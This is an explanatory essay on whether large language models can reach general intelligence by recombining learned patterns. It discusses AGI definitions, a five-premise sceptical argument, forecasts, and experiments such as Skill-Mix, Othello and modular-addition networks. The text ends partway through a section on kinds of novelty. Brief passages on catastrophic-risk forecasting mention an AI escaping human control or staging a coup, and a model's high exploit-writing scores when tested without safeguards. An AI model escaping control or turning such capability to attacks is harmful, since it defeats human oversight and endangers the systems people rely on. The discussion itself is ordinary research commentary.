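# Can language models reach general intelligence by recombining learned patterns in an unpredictable world?

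## The argument in five premises

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs, as do software agents that write code, search the web and operate computers. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs can reach general intelligence, roughly the ability to handle or learn the full range of tasks that humans can. Many who doubt it argue that LLMs only repeat and recombine patterns from their training data, while the world keeps producing situations that the data do not cover. They add that the data needed to close this gap grow faster than anyone can train a model on them.

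### How developers train a language model

Training starts with a very large body of text, much of it from the internet and from digitized books. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings such as common words, word stems, digits and punctuation marks. The network receives a stretch of tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next. After "The cat sat on the" it might give "mat" a probability of 0.25 and "Tuesday" almost nothing. The training program then looks up the token that really followed and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token. If the token was "mat", the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39; it would be zero only for a network that had put all its probability on "mat". For a whole text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, training lowers the sum

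−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Training uses gradient descent, which shifts the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the loss.

Predicting text well takes more than grammar. A network that has to continue a physics solution will do better if its weights capture some physics. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, regards next-word prediction as a special task because a system that masters it learns a good deal about the world along the way.

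In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and developers reward good results. For the chatbots of 2022, the reward came from human ratings. Developers have since added tasks with checkable answers, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model writes many attempts, a checker marks each one, and training then makes the token choices in the successful attempts more probable. *GPT-6 Astra* lists pretraining (the next-token stage), reinforcement learning and alignment work as the ingredients of OpenAI's September 2026 model. The second stage complicates the phrase "patterns from the training data", because the model wrote the successful attempts itself, and some of them may contain solutions that no human had written down.

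After training, developers freeze the weights, so conversations don't change them. The model answers a question by choosing a token, appending it to the text, and repeating. Anything it picks up during the conversation stays in its input and is lost with that input unless other software stores it.

Suppose a developer trains a network on 10,000 sums of two three-digit numbers. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of these numbers, so nearly every sum in a later test will be absent from the training data. The test sums still come from the training distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which different inputs appear in the training data. Getting these new sums right is ordinary generalization, which all machine learning depends on. A sum of two six-digit numbers is out of distribution, because it has zero probability under the training distribution. A network whose weights encode the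 schoolbook rule for carrying digits will still get it right. A network that estimates each answer from the most similar sums in its training set will probably fail, even though both networks may have scored about the same on three-digit sums.

### What would count as general intelligence

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, treats intelligence as a ratio. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, it is the ratio of the range of new situations in which a system can act appropriately to the information it has to work with, whether built in or learned from experience. Skill at a given task is therefore poor evidence of intelligence, because engineers can produce it by supplying more data. Chollet points out that with near-infinite training data, even a crude program that looks up the most similar past case could play video games at a superhuman level,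 but only while the rules stayed the same.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI instead defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition applies regardless of how a system acquired its abilities. If a company could train a model separately on every job in the economy, at whatever expense, the result would qualify.

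A third family of definitions compares machines with the range of human mental abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask whether a system matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use a standard theory from intelligence testing to split cognition into ten abilities, each counting for 10% of the score, and adapt human tests to machines. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them, as expected of systems with frozen weights. Hendrycks and colleagues state that they measure "human-level" and not "economy-level" AI.

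Whether a model counts as generally intelligent depends heavily on which of these definitions one picks. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked one claim against several families of definition, namely that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance and failed under those that require a full human profile of abilities or efficient learning of new skills. It was undecided under the economic definition because evidence about machines replacing labour was lacking. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so particular verdicts may be out of date. The paper also cites expert surveys in which changing only the wording shifts the forecast by decades. The median year for machines that do every task better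 and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while full automation of labour did not reach a 50% chance until 2116.

Newer models have not settled the question. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, February 2026) answered yes. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) noted that neither man gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. The evidence is changing even under Chollet's demanding definition, since the model scored as high as 99.9% on the latest ARC-AGI test, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize. The foundation, which runs the test, warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof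 of AGI. Joscha Bach, who helped start the AGI field, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet first.

The case against language models fits Chollet's definition most closely because it is about novelty. It has force under the economic definition only if workers keep facing situations in their ordinary work that are unlike any on record, which is a contested factual claim.

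### The premises and the conclusion

Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Language models work by repeating and recombining patterns from their training data.
2. Repeating and recombining patterns gives correct results only for inputs near the training data.
3. The world keeps producing situations that are far from any data collected.
4. The amount of data needed to cover those situations grows too fast for training to keep up.
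5. A model cannot make up the shortfall by learning in the situation itself.

Conclusion: language models cannot reach general intelligence.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that a model fails on cases far from its data, and premise 3 implies that such cases will never stop arising. The argument needs premise 4 because developers could otherwise keep collecting data until the strange cases became familiar. It also needs premise 5 because the model could otherwise work out new situations on the spot, as people do. Refuting premise 2, 3, 4 or 5 would therefore defeat the argument, although its conclusion might still be true for some other reason.

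Premise 1 serves only to explain why premise 2 should hold. Someone who could show by experiment that language models fail on everything far from their training data would not need to know how the models work inside. Premise 1 also does not rule out general intelligence by itself. If combinations of a modest stock of patterns covered every situation a person could meet, a machine that only recombines patterns might be fully general. Chollet thinks the world is like this. His kaleidoscope hypothesis holds that a small number of "atoms of meaning" make up everything we experience, and that intelligence consists in extracting them and recombining them on the fly. He thinks classic language models lack the second ability, because they retrieve stored patterns and blend neighbouring ones but cannot assemble new programs from old parts. So one of the argument's best-known defenders would remove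 the word "recombining" from premise 1, and much of the dispute depends on what the word means.

The argument also has an unstated premise, that general intelligence requires success in the situations at issue. These have to be situations that humans manage with their own limited experience, because failures on problems that also defeat people should not count against a machine. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 forum post that weighs the evidence on both sides, gives the example of seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe, which has simple rules but which almost nobody can play in their head.

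### Where the argument comes from

The popular version of the argument goes back to the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined in a 2021 paper on the dangers of ever larger language models. ("Stochastic" means involving chance.) They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how probable the combinations are, without any reference to meaning. This claim about meaning is close to premise 1, but the paper did not argue about how fast data requirements grow or about learning after training. It also predates ChatGPT and the use of rewards to train models on checkable problems. In 2024, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* took the limits of language models seriously but still called the parrot claim "obviously false at this point", because models appear to build internal representations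 of the world.

By then critics had largely shifted their focus from meaning to novelty. In early 2024 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told a scientific meeting that the core of understanding is "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation". Science News reported her remarks in *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*, along with experiments in which the GPT models of the day did worse than people once a familiar puzzle used an unfamiliar alphabet.

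Chollet's textbook has the most systematic version. Its closing chapter on the future of AI describes a trained network as a big curve fitted to data, or an "interpolative database" that answers by blending stored examples. Such a system achieves what he calls local generalization, which means it handles variations that its training data sampled densely, but its answers quickly stop making sense beyond them. He writes that a network trained in the usual way would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches to land a rocket on the moon, whereas humans used physics and needed one or a few. He argues that evolution produced intelligence because each day differs from every day an animal or its ancestors have known, so no fixed set of behaviours could prepare it for its life. The database is also fixed, and it can draw only on past data.

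The chapter contains all five premises, but Chollet no longer applies the fifth to every system built on a language model. He writes that since 2024 the field has moved to test-time adaptation, in which a system searches through possible solutions, or even adjusts some of its weights, while it works on a problem. He says OpenAI's o3, a model of this type from December 2024, showed the first signs of "genuine fluid intelligence", though at a very high cost per puzzle.

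*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025) is the fullest statement of the case and includes a forecast. It was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money, and was originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence". Bouchard argues that general intelligence means learning quickly from very little, that current systems learn extremely slowly, and that making them bigger will not change this. The main comparison is with DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, which needed thousands of times more practice than a human professional. Bouchard also gives five reasons why scale cannot compensate for slow learning.

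The first reason is physical limits. Bouchard cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up the reinforcement learning of language models by as much again as developers already have would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the Earth now generates in a year, for only a modest improvement. Second, Bouchard argues that models cannot learn from video the way they learn from text, and that a general intelligence must be able to see. Third, some of the necessary data are missing. Psychotherapy sessions and closed-door negotiations are almost never recorded, and a factory worker's obscure tool may appear in few videos or none. Fourth, opponents change their tactics and jobs change their demands, so a skill in the human sense includes adapting to a change after seeing it once or a few times. Fifth, models generalize weakly even where data are plentiful and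 the task stays the same. As evidence, Bouchard claims that no language model had yet produced a correct new idea in any field. That claim was common in 2025 but did not hold up in 2026, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

These reasons line up only roughly with the five premises. Missing recordings and the electricity bill both support premise 4, that coverage is out of reach. The point about changing jobs combines premise 3 with premise 5, and weak generalization is premise 2. The point about video fits somewhat less well, since it concerns data that models use badly rather than a shortage of data. Bouchard's position on premise 5 is subtler than the word "frozen" suggests. In a comment under *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, she grants, for the sake of argument, that systems might one day keep learning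 from new experience as it arrives, but replies that they would still learn far too slowly for it to help. Her main objection is therefore about sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience, and updating a system's weights every night would not resolve it.

Bouchard concludes from these premises that the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 is "significantly less than" 1 in 1,000. In late November 2025 she extended the forecast to the end of 2034 and put the chance at under 1 in 5,000. A commenter who worked at the Forecasting Research Institute cited its survey, in which experts and experienced forecasters gave a median 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, with AI systems able to surpass the best human minds and workers. The commenter thought 23% was much too high and had probably put it at 2 or 3%, which is still many times Bouchard's figure.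 The commenter also disputed the physical argument, saying that nobody knows how much computation AGI would take and that much recent progress has come from better algorithms, which need no extra power stations.

The objection seems right. Suppose the case against language models had a 5% chance of containing a serious mistake, and that if it did, AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2032. That alone gives AGI a 0.5% chance, five times the forecast's ceiling. With the same 10%, staying under 0.1% requires being about 99% sure of the whole chain of reasoning. Some of that certainty comes from how AGI is defined. In an earlier post, *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard requires an AGI to at least equal humans in data efficiency, reliability, adapting to new problems and creativity. A machine that did every office job in the world, but needed ten thousand times as much practice as a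 human, would fail that test, so the forecast would still be correct.

### What is at stake for forecasts of catastrophic risk

Many people who worry about an AI catastrophe, such as a system escaping human control, expect the danger to come with general intelligence. How soon they expect it depends in large part on whether language models can get there. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* argues that if nothing fundamental stands in the way, short forecasts become much easier to believe. One such forecast came from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called AI able to replace a remote worker by 2027 "strikingly plausible". But if language models cannot reason in new situations, and neither scale nor added software fixes this, dangerous AGI is at least one major breakthrough away. The post finds it hard to imagine an AI carrying out a coup if it cannot schedule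 a meeting with its co-conspirators. In an update four months later, its author wrote that OpenAI's o1-preview had done much better on the planning puzzles that earlier models failed, and counted this as significant evidence for general reasoning.

Even if the argument is sound, concluding that AGI is not coming soon requires a further premise, that whatever replaces language models will take a long time to arrive. Scott Alexander disputes this premise in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He lists the discoveries that led to today's models, including deep learning in its modern form (2010) and the transformer (2017), the network design behind nearly all of them. He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the remaining wait will be about as long as the wait so far. In its usual mathematical form, if *a* years have passed since the last advance of a given size,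 the chance that the next one takes more than *t* further years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The median wait is therefore *a*, which is nine years for an advance on the scale of the transformer and sixteen for one on the scale of deep learning. The chance that the advance has arrived reaches 25% at *t* = *a*/3, or after about three years and five years respectively. Alexander concludes that even someone convinced that AGI needs another revolution of that size should give it a one-in-four chance of coming within three to five years.

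The formula also leaves a one-in-four chance that the wait exceeds 3*a*, which is 27 years in the one case and 48 in the other, though he mentions this only as a "heavy tail". The estimate rests on very few past events, and Alexander's list has a gap of 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967 and modern deep learning. He answers that the number of AI researchers has grown enormously since, and that AI will increasingly help with the search. A reader commenting under *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* had sketched such a route, in which larger language models automate the search for better designs and a model built on one of those designs becomes AGI. Another commenter doubted it, arguing that language models are inherently bad at searching in an unfamiliar domain.

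Bouchard anticipates a reply of this kind in an earlier post, arguing that even if someone found the right paradigm tomorrow, getting from the first idea to working AGI would almost certainly take more than seven years. Alexander thinks this process is now faster. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and by his account most of that time went on scaling up, whereas a new idea today could use computing power that already exists. He may be too optimistic, because a new method might not run well on machines and software that companies built for the old one. Even so, a sceptic who grants Alexander's 25% chance of a new paradigm in the next few years and still puts AGI below 0.1% must show that such a paradigm would have less than a 1-in-250 chance of leading to AGI in the time remaining. The five premises are about language models, so they cannot justify so low a probability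 for methods that nobody has seen yet.

Some serious harms could also come before general intelligence. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested it without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users, to see how well it could turn known software flaws into working attacks. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on one benchmark, ExploitBench, up from its predecessor's 78.5%, and 42.4% on another, up from 30.3%. People still argue about whether the model is a general intelligence, but an attacker who got hold of it without its safeguards could break into computer systems either way.

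## Repeating, recombining and learning a rule

Premise 1 covers several ways of producing an answer, and their outputs can look alike. A model might recall a stored passage, recombine stored parts, or apply the rule that generated the data. The network from the earlier example, which trained on 10,000 of the 810,000 possible sums of two three-digit numbers, illustrates the difference.

If the network has simply stored its 10,000 sums, it answers those perfectly and can do nothing with the other 800,000.

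Suppose instead that the network has stored a table for each column. The units table needs 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, and each entry gives the digit to write down and whether to carry. The tens table needs 200, because each pair can occur with or without a carry from the units. The hundreds table needs 162, because leading digits run only from 1 to 9. These 462 entries are enough to get all 810,000 sums right, and 10,000 random examples will cover each entry dozens of times. But the network has no table for the fourth column, which it would need to add two six-digit numbers.

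A network with the schoolbook rule for addition has one table of 200 entries, which it uses for every column, and an instruction to move one column left and repeat. It can add numbers of any length.

The column tables and the schoolbook rule give identical answers on three-digit sums, so finding out which one a network has requires testing it on longer numbers or examining its internal workings. The example also shows that "recombining" is ambiguous. The schoolbook rule is a way of recombining 200 stored facts, and it differs from the column tables only because its way of joining them works at any length. If a critic who says that language models only recombine patterns means something like the column tables, premise 2 follows, but premise 1 needs evidence. If the critic means any assembly of learned parts, premise 1 is easy to accept, but there is then no reason to expect failure far from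 the training data.

### How far recombination reaches

Even without general rules, recombination goes far beyond the training data. Take 1,000 skills, such as using a metaphor, working out what a pronoun refers to, or applying a bit of everyday physics. The number of ways to choose five of them is

(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion.

A training set of 10 trillion tokens contains 100 billion passages of 100 tokens each. If every passage showed a different set of five skills, they would cover about 1.2% of the possible sets. Coverage could be higher if each passage used more skills. A passage with ten skills contains 252 different sets of five, so 100 billion such passages could in principle cover every set. But the number of possible sets rises steeply with the total number of skills. With 10,000 skills there are about 830 quadrillion sets of five, and even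 the ten-skill passages would cover at most 0.003% of them.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, tried to explain why larger models should get better at combinations of skills they have never seen. In their theory, text consists of many short pieces, and understanding each piece takes several skills drawn at random from a long list. Multiple-choice questions test this understanding. A classic example is the question of who feared violence in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Answering it requires understanding pronouns and knowing something about councils and demonstrations. A model's competence in a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly across all the pieces that need that skill.

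Arora and Goyal then divide a model's loss into two parts. One is unavoidable, because more than one next word is often reasonable. The other, which they call excess entropy, reflects misunderstanding. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how the loss falls as models and data grow, imply that making both ten times larger cuts the excess roughly in half. Arora and Goyal assume that wrong answers to the questions fall in proportion to the excess. Because the skills are mixed at random, most of them will have an error rate not far above the average, whichever pieces the model gets wrong.

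Arora and Goyal extend their argument from single skills to combinations by joining the pieces in pairs. A model fails on a pair if it fails on either half, so the failure rate at most doubles. A model with half the errors therefore does as well on pairs of skills as the earlier model did on single skills. Each tenfold increase in scale doubles the number of skills that can be combined at the old standard, so three increases allow sets of eight. If a model trained on 10 billion tokens was good at each of 10,000 skills, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens should be good at most sets of eight. There are more than 10²⁷ such sets, so the larger model can have seen almost none of them.

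The theory assumes part of this conclusion. If most fresh text involves new combinations of skills, then a model can't predict fresh text well without handling new combinations, and according to the scaling laws, larger models do predict it well. The theory also doesn't specify what the basic skills are or how a network combines them, as *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out. Its guarantees hold only for text drawn from the training distribution. It therefore gives good reason to expect new combinations of familiar skills in familiar kinds of text, but no reason to expect success on six-digit sums after training on three-digit ones.

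*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned the counting argument into a test. The researchers collected 101 language skills, each with a Wikipedia entry or listing, and 100 topics that are rare in ordinary text, such as sewing. For each question they picked *k* skills and one topic at random, then asked a model to write about the topic in at most *k* − 1 sentences while showing all the skills. One question asked for a passage on duelling that used a metaphor, a statistical syllogism, everyday physics and self-serving bias. In GPT-4's answer, the duellist says that victory is as certain as an object falling to the ground and that any defeat would be the battlefield's fault. When the researchers took the four-skill test themselves, they needed more than seven minutes per question.

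GPT-4 earned full marks on 94% of the questions with two skills, 52% with four and 29% with six, counting the best of three attempts. GPT-3.5 dropped from 53% with two skills to 8% with four, and LLaMA-2-70B, an open model, dropped from 28% to zero. In a stricter version, Yu and colleagues removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text named it. GPT-4 then scored 12% with five skills and 8% with six.

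To check whether GPT-4 could have copied its answers, they estimated what share of the combinations a large training set would contain. If each skill appears in a fraction *p* of sentences, each topic in a fraction *q*, and the data have *L* sentences, then the share of combinations of *k* skills and a topic that occur in the data is at most about *pᵏqL*. With their estimates (*p* = 0.0144, *q* = 0.0022 and *L* = 50 billion), that is 7% for five skills and 0.1% for six. GPT-4 got 12% and 8% right, so a good part of its correct five-skill answers and nearly all its correct six-skill answers must have used combinations that were not in the data.

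The calculation assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. It also uses a public data set in place of GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not released, and GPT-4 graded its own answers. The gap for six skills is wide enough to remain despite a fair amount of error from these sources. Yu and colleagues present the result as evidence that GPT-4 goes beyond a "stochastic parrot", which they define as using combinations of skills and topics absent from its training data. Their test therefore refutes the claim that the model only repeats, but it is consistent with the claim that the model only recombines.

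Learning separate skills does not ensure that a model can combine them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that a model given further training on two component skills remained far behind one trained directly on tasks that needed both. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that open models often failed to combine skills they had seen only as examples in the prompt. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on separate skills did little to teach two small models to switch between them, but training on mixed tasks did teach them to switch.

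### Networks that learned a rule

Evidence that a network can go beyond recombination comes mostly from small networks trained on games or arithmetic, where researchers know the true rule and can look for it inside the network. The best-known case uses Othello, a game on an 8-by-8 board in which each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the player's own, flipping it to the player's colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of moves. The network was not given the board or the rules. Given the start of a new game, it predicted an illegal next move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

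Memory of whole games cannot explain this, because the number of possible games is far too large. As a further check, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and so a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the rest still erred only 0.02% of the time. (Some of the missing positions may have been familiar anyway, since different orders of moves can lead to the same board.)

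They then looked for the board inside the network. A probe is a small separate program trained to read a fact, such as the colour of the disc on a given square, from the numbers passing between a network's layers. Their probes got 1.7% of squares wrong in the trained network and about 26% in an untrained one. A probe may pick up information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the numbers until the probe's output showed a changed disc. The network's predicted moves then fitted the edited board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position compared with 2.68 without the edit. This worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce, and which were therefore out of distribution, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. This is the strongest result in the study, because a network that relied on stored sequences of moves would have had none that matched those boards.

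Later work strengthened the finding. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the board has a simple form inside the same network if each disc is labelled by whether it belongs to the player about to move, rather than by its colour. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models formed very similar internal layouts of the board. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but they failed in roughly 3 to 6% of cases when asked for two moves in a row. With only 2,000 training games, they got even single moves wrong between a third and three quarters of the time. The networks seem to need a great many games to form a usable representation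 of the board.

Modular addition gives a cleaner example of a rule, because researchers have written down the method that the network uses. Modular addition works like a clock. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 50 = 37. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers on part of the table for operations like this. The networks soon got every training example right but still did no better than chance on the others. They got the unseen examples right much later, in one case after about a thousand times as many training steps. The researchers called this delayed success grokking.

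Neel Nanda and colleagues then took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the table. The network places each number *a* on a circle at the angle 2π*ka*/113, for a handful of whole numbers *k*. It combines the two angles using the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. It then scores each possible answer *c* by

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

which is largest when *c* is the correct sum. This is an exact method that gradient descent found after it had already memorized the examples. It still has a limit, though. Each number has its own token, so the network can combine any two numbers it has trained on, but it has no angle for a token it has never met.

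### Good predictions from the wrong rule

A network can also predict well without having learned the rule its designers wanted it to learn. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route on 97% of trips it had not seen, so by the usual tests it appeared to have learned the street map.

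Those tests mainly check whether the next move is legal, and Vafa and colleagues show that this can prove very little. In a game where players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full, a program that ignores the grid and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are hardly ever full. Vafa and colleagues added two harder tests. If two routes with the same destination have reached the same corner, the network should allow the same onward directions after both. If two routes have reached different corners, the onward directions it allows should differ wherever the real options do. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 on the first test, and 0.35 and 0.20 on two versions of the second.

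When researchers drew the map implied by a network's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. These flaws affected trips when the researchers randomly forced the network off its chosen route. The table shows the share of those trips that still reached their destination by real streets.

| Training routes | No detours | Detour at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 50% |
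|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The last row suggests that the trouble lay more in the data than in the transformer. Random walks pass through the streets in every possible order, including ones drivers would normally avoid, and a network trained on them handled detours almost perfectly. That network also saw the most data, but the simulated-traffic network, which was just as large and had a third as many trips as the random-walk network, did no better than the one trained on shortest routes. Similarly, in Othello, the network trained on random games passed the harder tests that the one trained on championship games failed. Even so, the random-walk network scored only 0.50 on recognizing that two routes had led to the same place, and its map also contained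 the strange flyovers.

In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. They then gave the network a little more training to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had learned Newton's law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², should have picked this up quickly. Its force predictions were poor, and a program that searches for formulas to fit them found a different absurd law in each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when they ran it on a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

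Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving each the positions of a planet and a few values of the force. Most results were poor. But the models were not told that the values were forces, so they had to guess what the quantity was before applying a law they could certainly have recited.

The 2025 study also suggests what such networks learn instead of the true rule. Othello networks trained to draw the board often put discs in the wrong places, but their drawings allowed exactly the right next moves. Training on next moves had rewarded them for learning only as much of the board as those moves required. The study also cites work on models trained on Othello and on mathematics that found "bags of heuristics", many small rules that each cover a few cases. When adding two numbers, for instance, one rule might settle the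 last digit of the answer and another its rough size. Such a collection is somewhere between the column tables and the schoolbook rule, and a network that relied on it could do well for a long time before anyone found the cases its rules didn't cover.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Vafa and colleagues' transformer had missed Newton's law when trained on planetary orbits. One reason was that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the network began training with no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead, and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their transformer then learned the shape of the orbit. Probes could recover the dimensions of the ellipse from the network almost perfectly, which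 amounts to the description of planetary motion that Johannes Kepler gave in the 17th century, before Newton explained it.

Newton's force appeared only when they shortened the network's memory to the last two positions. Probes then recovered the force with a fit of 0.999 out of 1, compared with about 0.9 for a window of 100 positions. The change makes sense because two positions are not enough to fit an ellipse but are enough to work out how the planet is accelerating. The shorter window also made predictions somewhat less accurate, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Training that rewards only prediction would therefore favor Kepler's ellipse over Newton's force.

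Supporters of premise 1 can point out that the researchers chose a window of two because they already knew Newton's law, and that they could not have done this for an unknown law. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and did not repeat the test of further training on forces, so they have not shown that the network would use the law on a new task. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the earlier failure to the transformer architecture itself. It also makes the distinction between patterns and rules less clear. The network that found ellipses had learned a correct rule for a planet circling a sun rather than merely memorizing orbits, though that rule answers fewer questions than Newton's law.

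This is a general difficulty, since infinitely many rules fit any finite set of data. Which rule a network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to learn some rules rather than others that fit equally well. The sceptical essay *Epicycles All The Way Down* takes the orbit study as a sign that language models mostly learn patterns and only sometimes learn the process that generates them. But a footnote in the essay reports the objection that the study shows only that the network did not learn the law under ordinary training, not that it could not represent it.

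### What a transformer can compute

Mathematicians have studied what a transformer can represent separately from what it learns. A transformer sends each token through a fixed stack of layers (the Othello network of Li and colleagues had eight), so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps before producing the next token. Vafa and colleagues cite a proof that even transformers with few layers can represent any finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The streets of Manhattan and the game of Othello both fit this description, so the taxi network could have contained a correct map.

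Other tasks need more steps as they get longer. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps the cups many times. Each swap acts on the result of the one before, and theorists expect that no model with a fixed number of layers can track the ball through any number of swaps in a single pass. Writing down where the ball is after each swap removes this limit, because the text becomes part of the model's input and the model runs through all its layers again for each new token. A model with *L* layers that writes *n* tokens can take about *L* × *n* steps in a row.

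In idealized models, writing out intermediate steps is enough for any computation. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* cites a theoretical paper showing that transformers that write out their steps can in principle do general reasoning, and a later one from 2024 that extends the result to large language models. Such a model could run any program that a computer could run with enough time and memory, using the written text as its memory. Real models have limited room for text and make mistakes in it. But the proofs rule out one argument against language models, that the design of a transformer confines it to blending stored examples. The written steps can also contain the rule itself, as when GPT-6 Astra built symbolic models of unfamiliar games.

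The proofs show only that suitable weights exist. Gradient descent might never find them, and results from the taxi network suggest why. Once the network produced the shortest route 97% of the time, a better map would have lowered its loss very little, because ordinary trips seldom reach the places where its map was wrong. Random walks reached those places constantly. The modular-addition network did find an exact rule, but only after training continued long past the point where it answered every training example correctly. Someone who had stopped at that point would have concluded that it could only memorize.

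A model can also have a rule without carrying it out reliably. The same forum post relays an argument by AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that many failures on long tasks come from small errors that add up. A model that follows the correct rule but gets each step right only 95% of the time will complete 15 steps without error 46% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 98.5% of the time. A wrong answer at the end of a long calculation is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the rule, unless someone checks where the calculation went wrong.

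## What counts as a novel situation

According to Premise 2, recombined patterns give correct results only near the training data, so the premise depends on what "near" means. A six-digit sum is far from three-digit training examples because it has more digits. Other situations are unfamiliar in different ways, and a learner that handles one kind of novelty may fail on another.

### Five kinds of novelty

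The mildest kind of novel situation is an input that is rare but possible. For example, a woman who has driven the same motorway for twenty years comes round a bend and finds a loose horse in her lane. She knows about horses and braking, and a large enough record of motorway driving would include a few loose horses, but she has no practice at avoiding one.

Other situations put familiar parts together in a new way. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with questions about films. A learner trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and is then asked "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", a new arrangement of parts it has already seen.

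A situation can also be novel because a value or length is outside the range of past experience. For example, a home cook who has never fed more than eight people might agree to cater for 200. The cook can multiply the amount of rice by 25, but the cooking time won't increase by the same factor.

Sometimes the input looks ordinary but the right answer has changed. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a word that expresses disapproval until slang turns it into praise. A program that learned from old film reviews might mistake "that car chase was sick" for a complaint.

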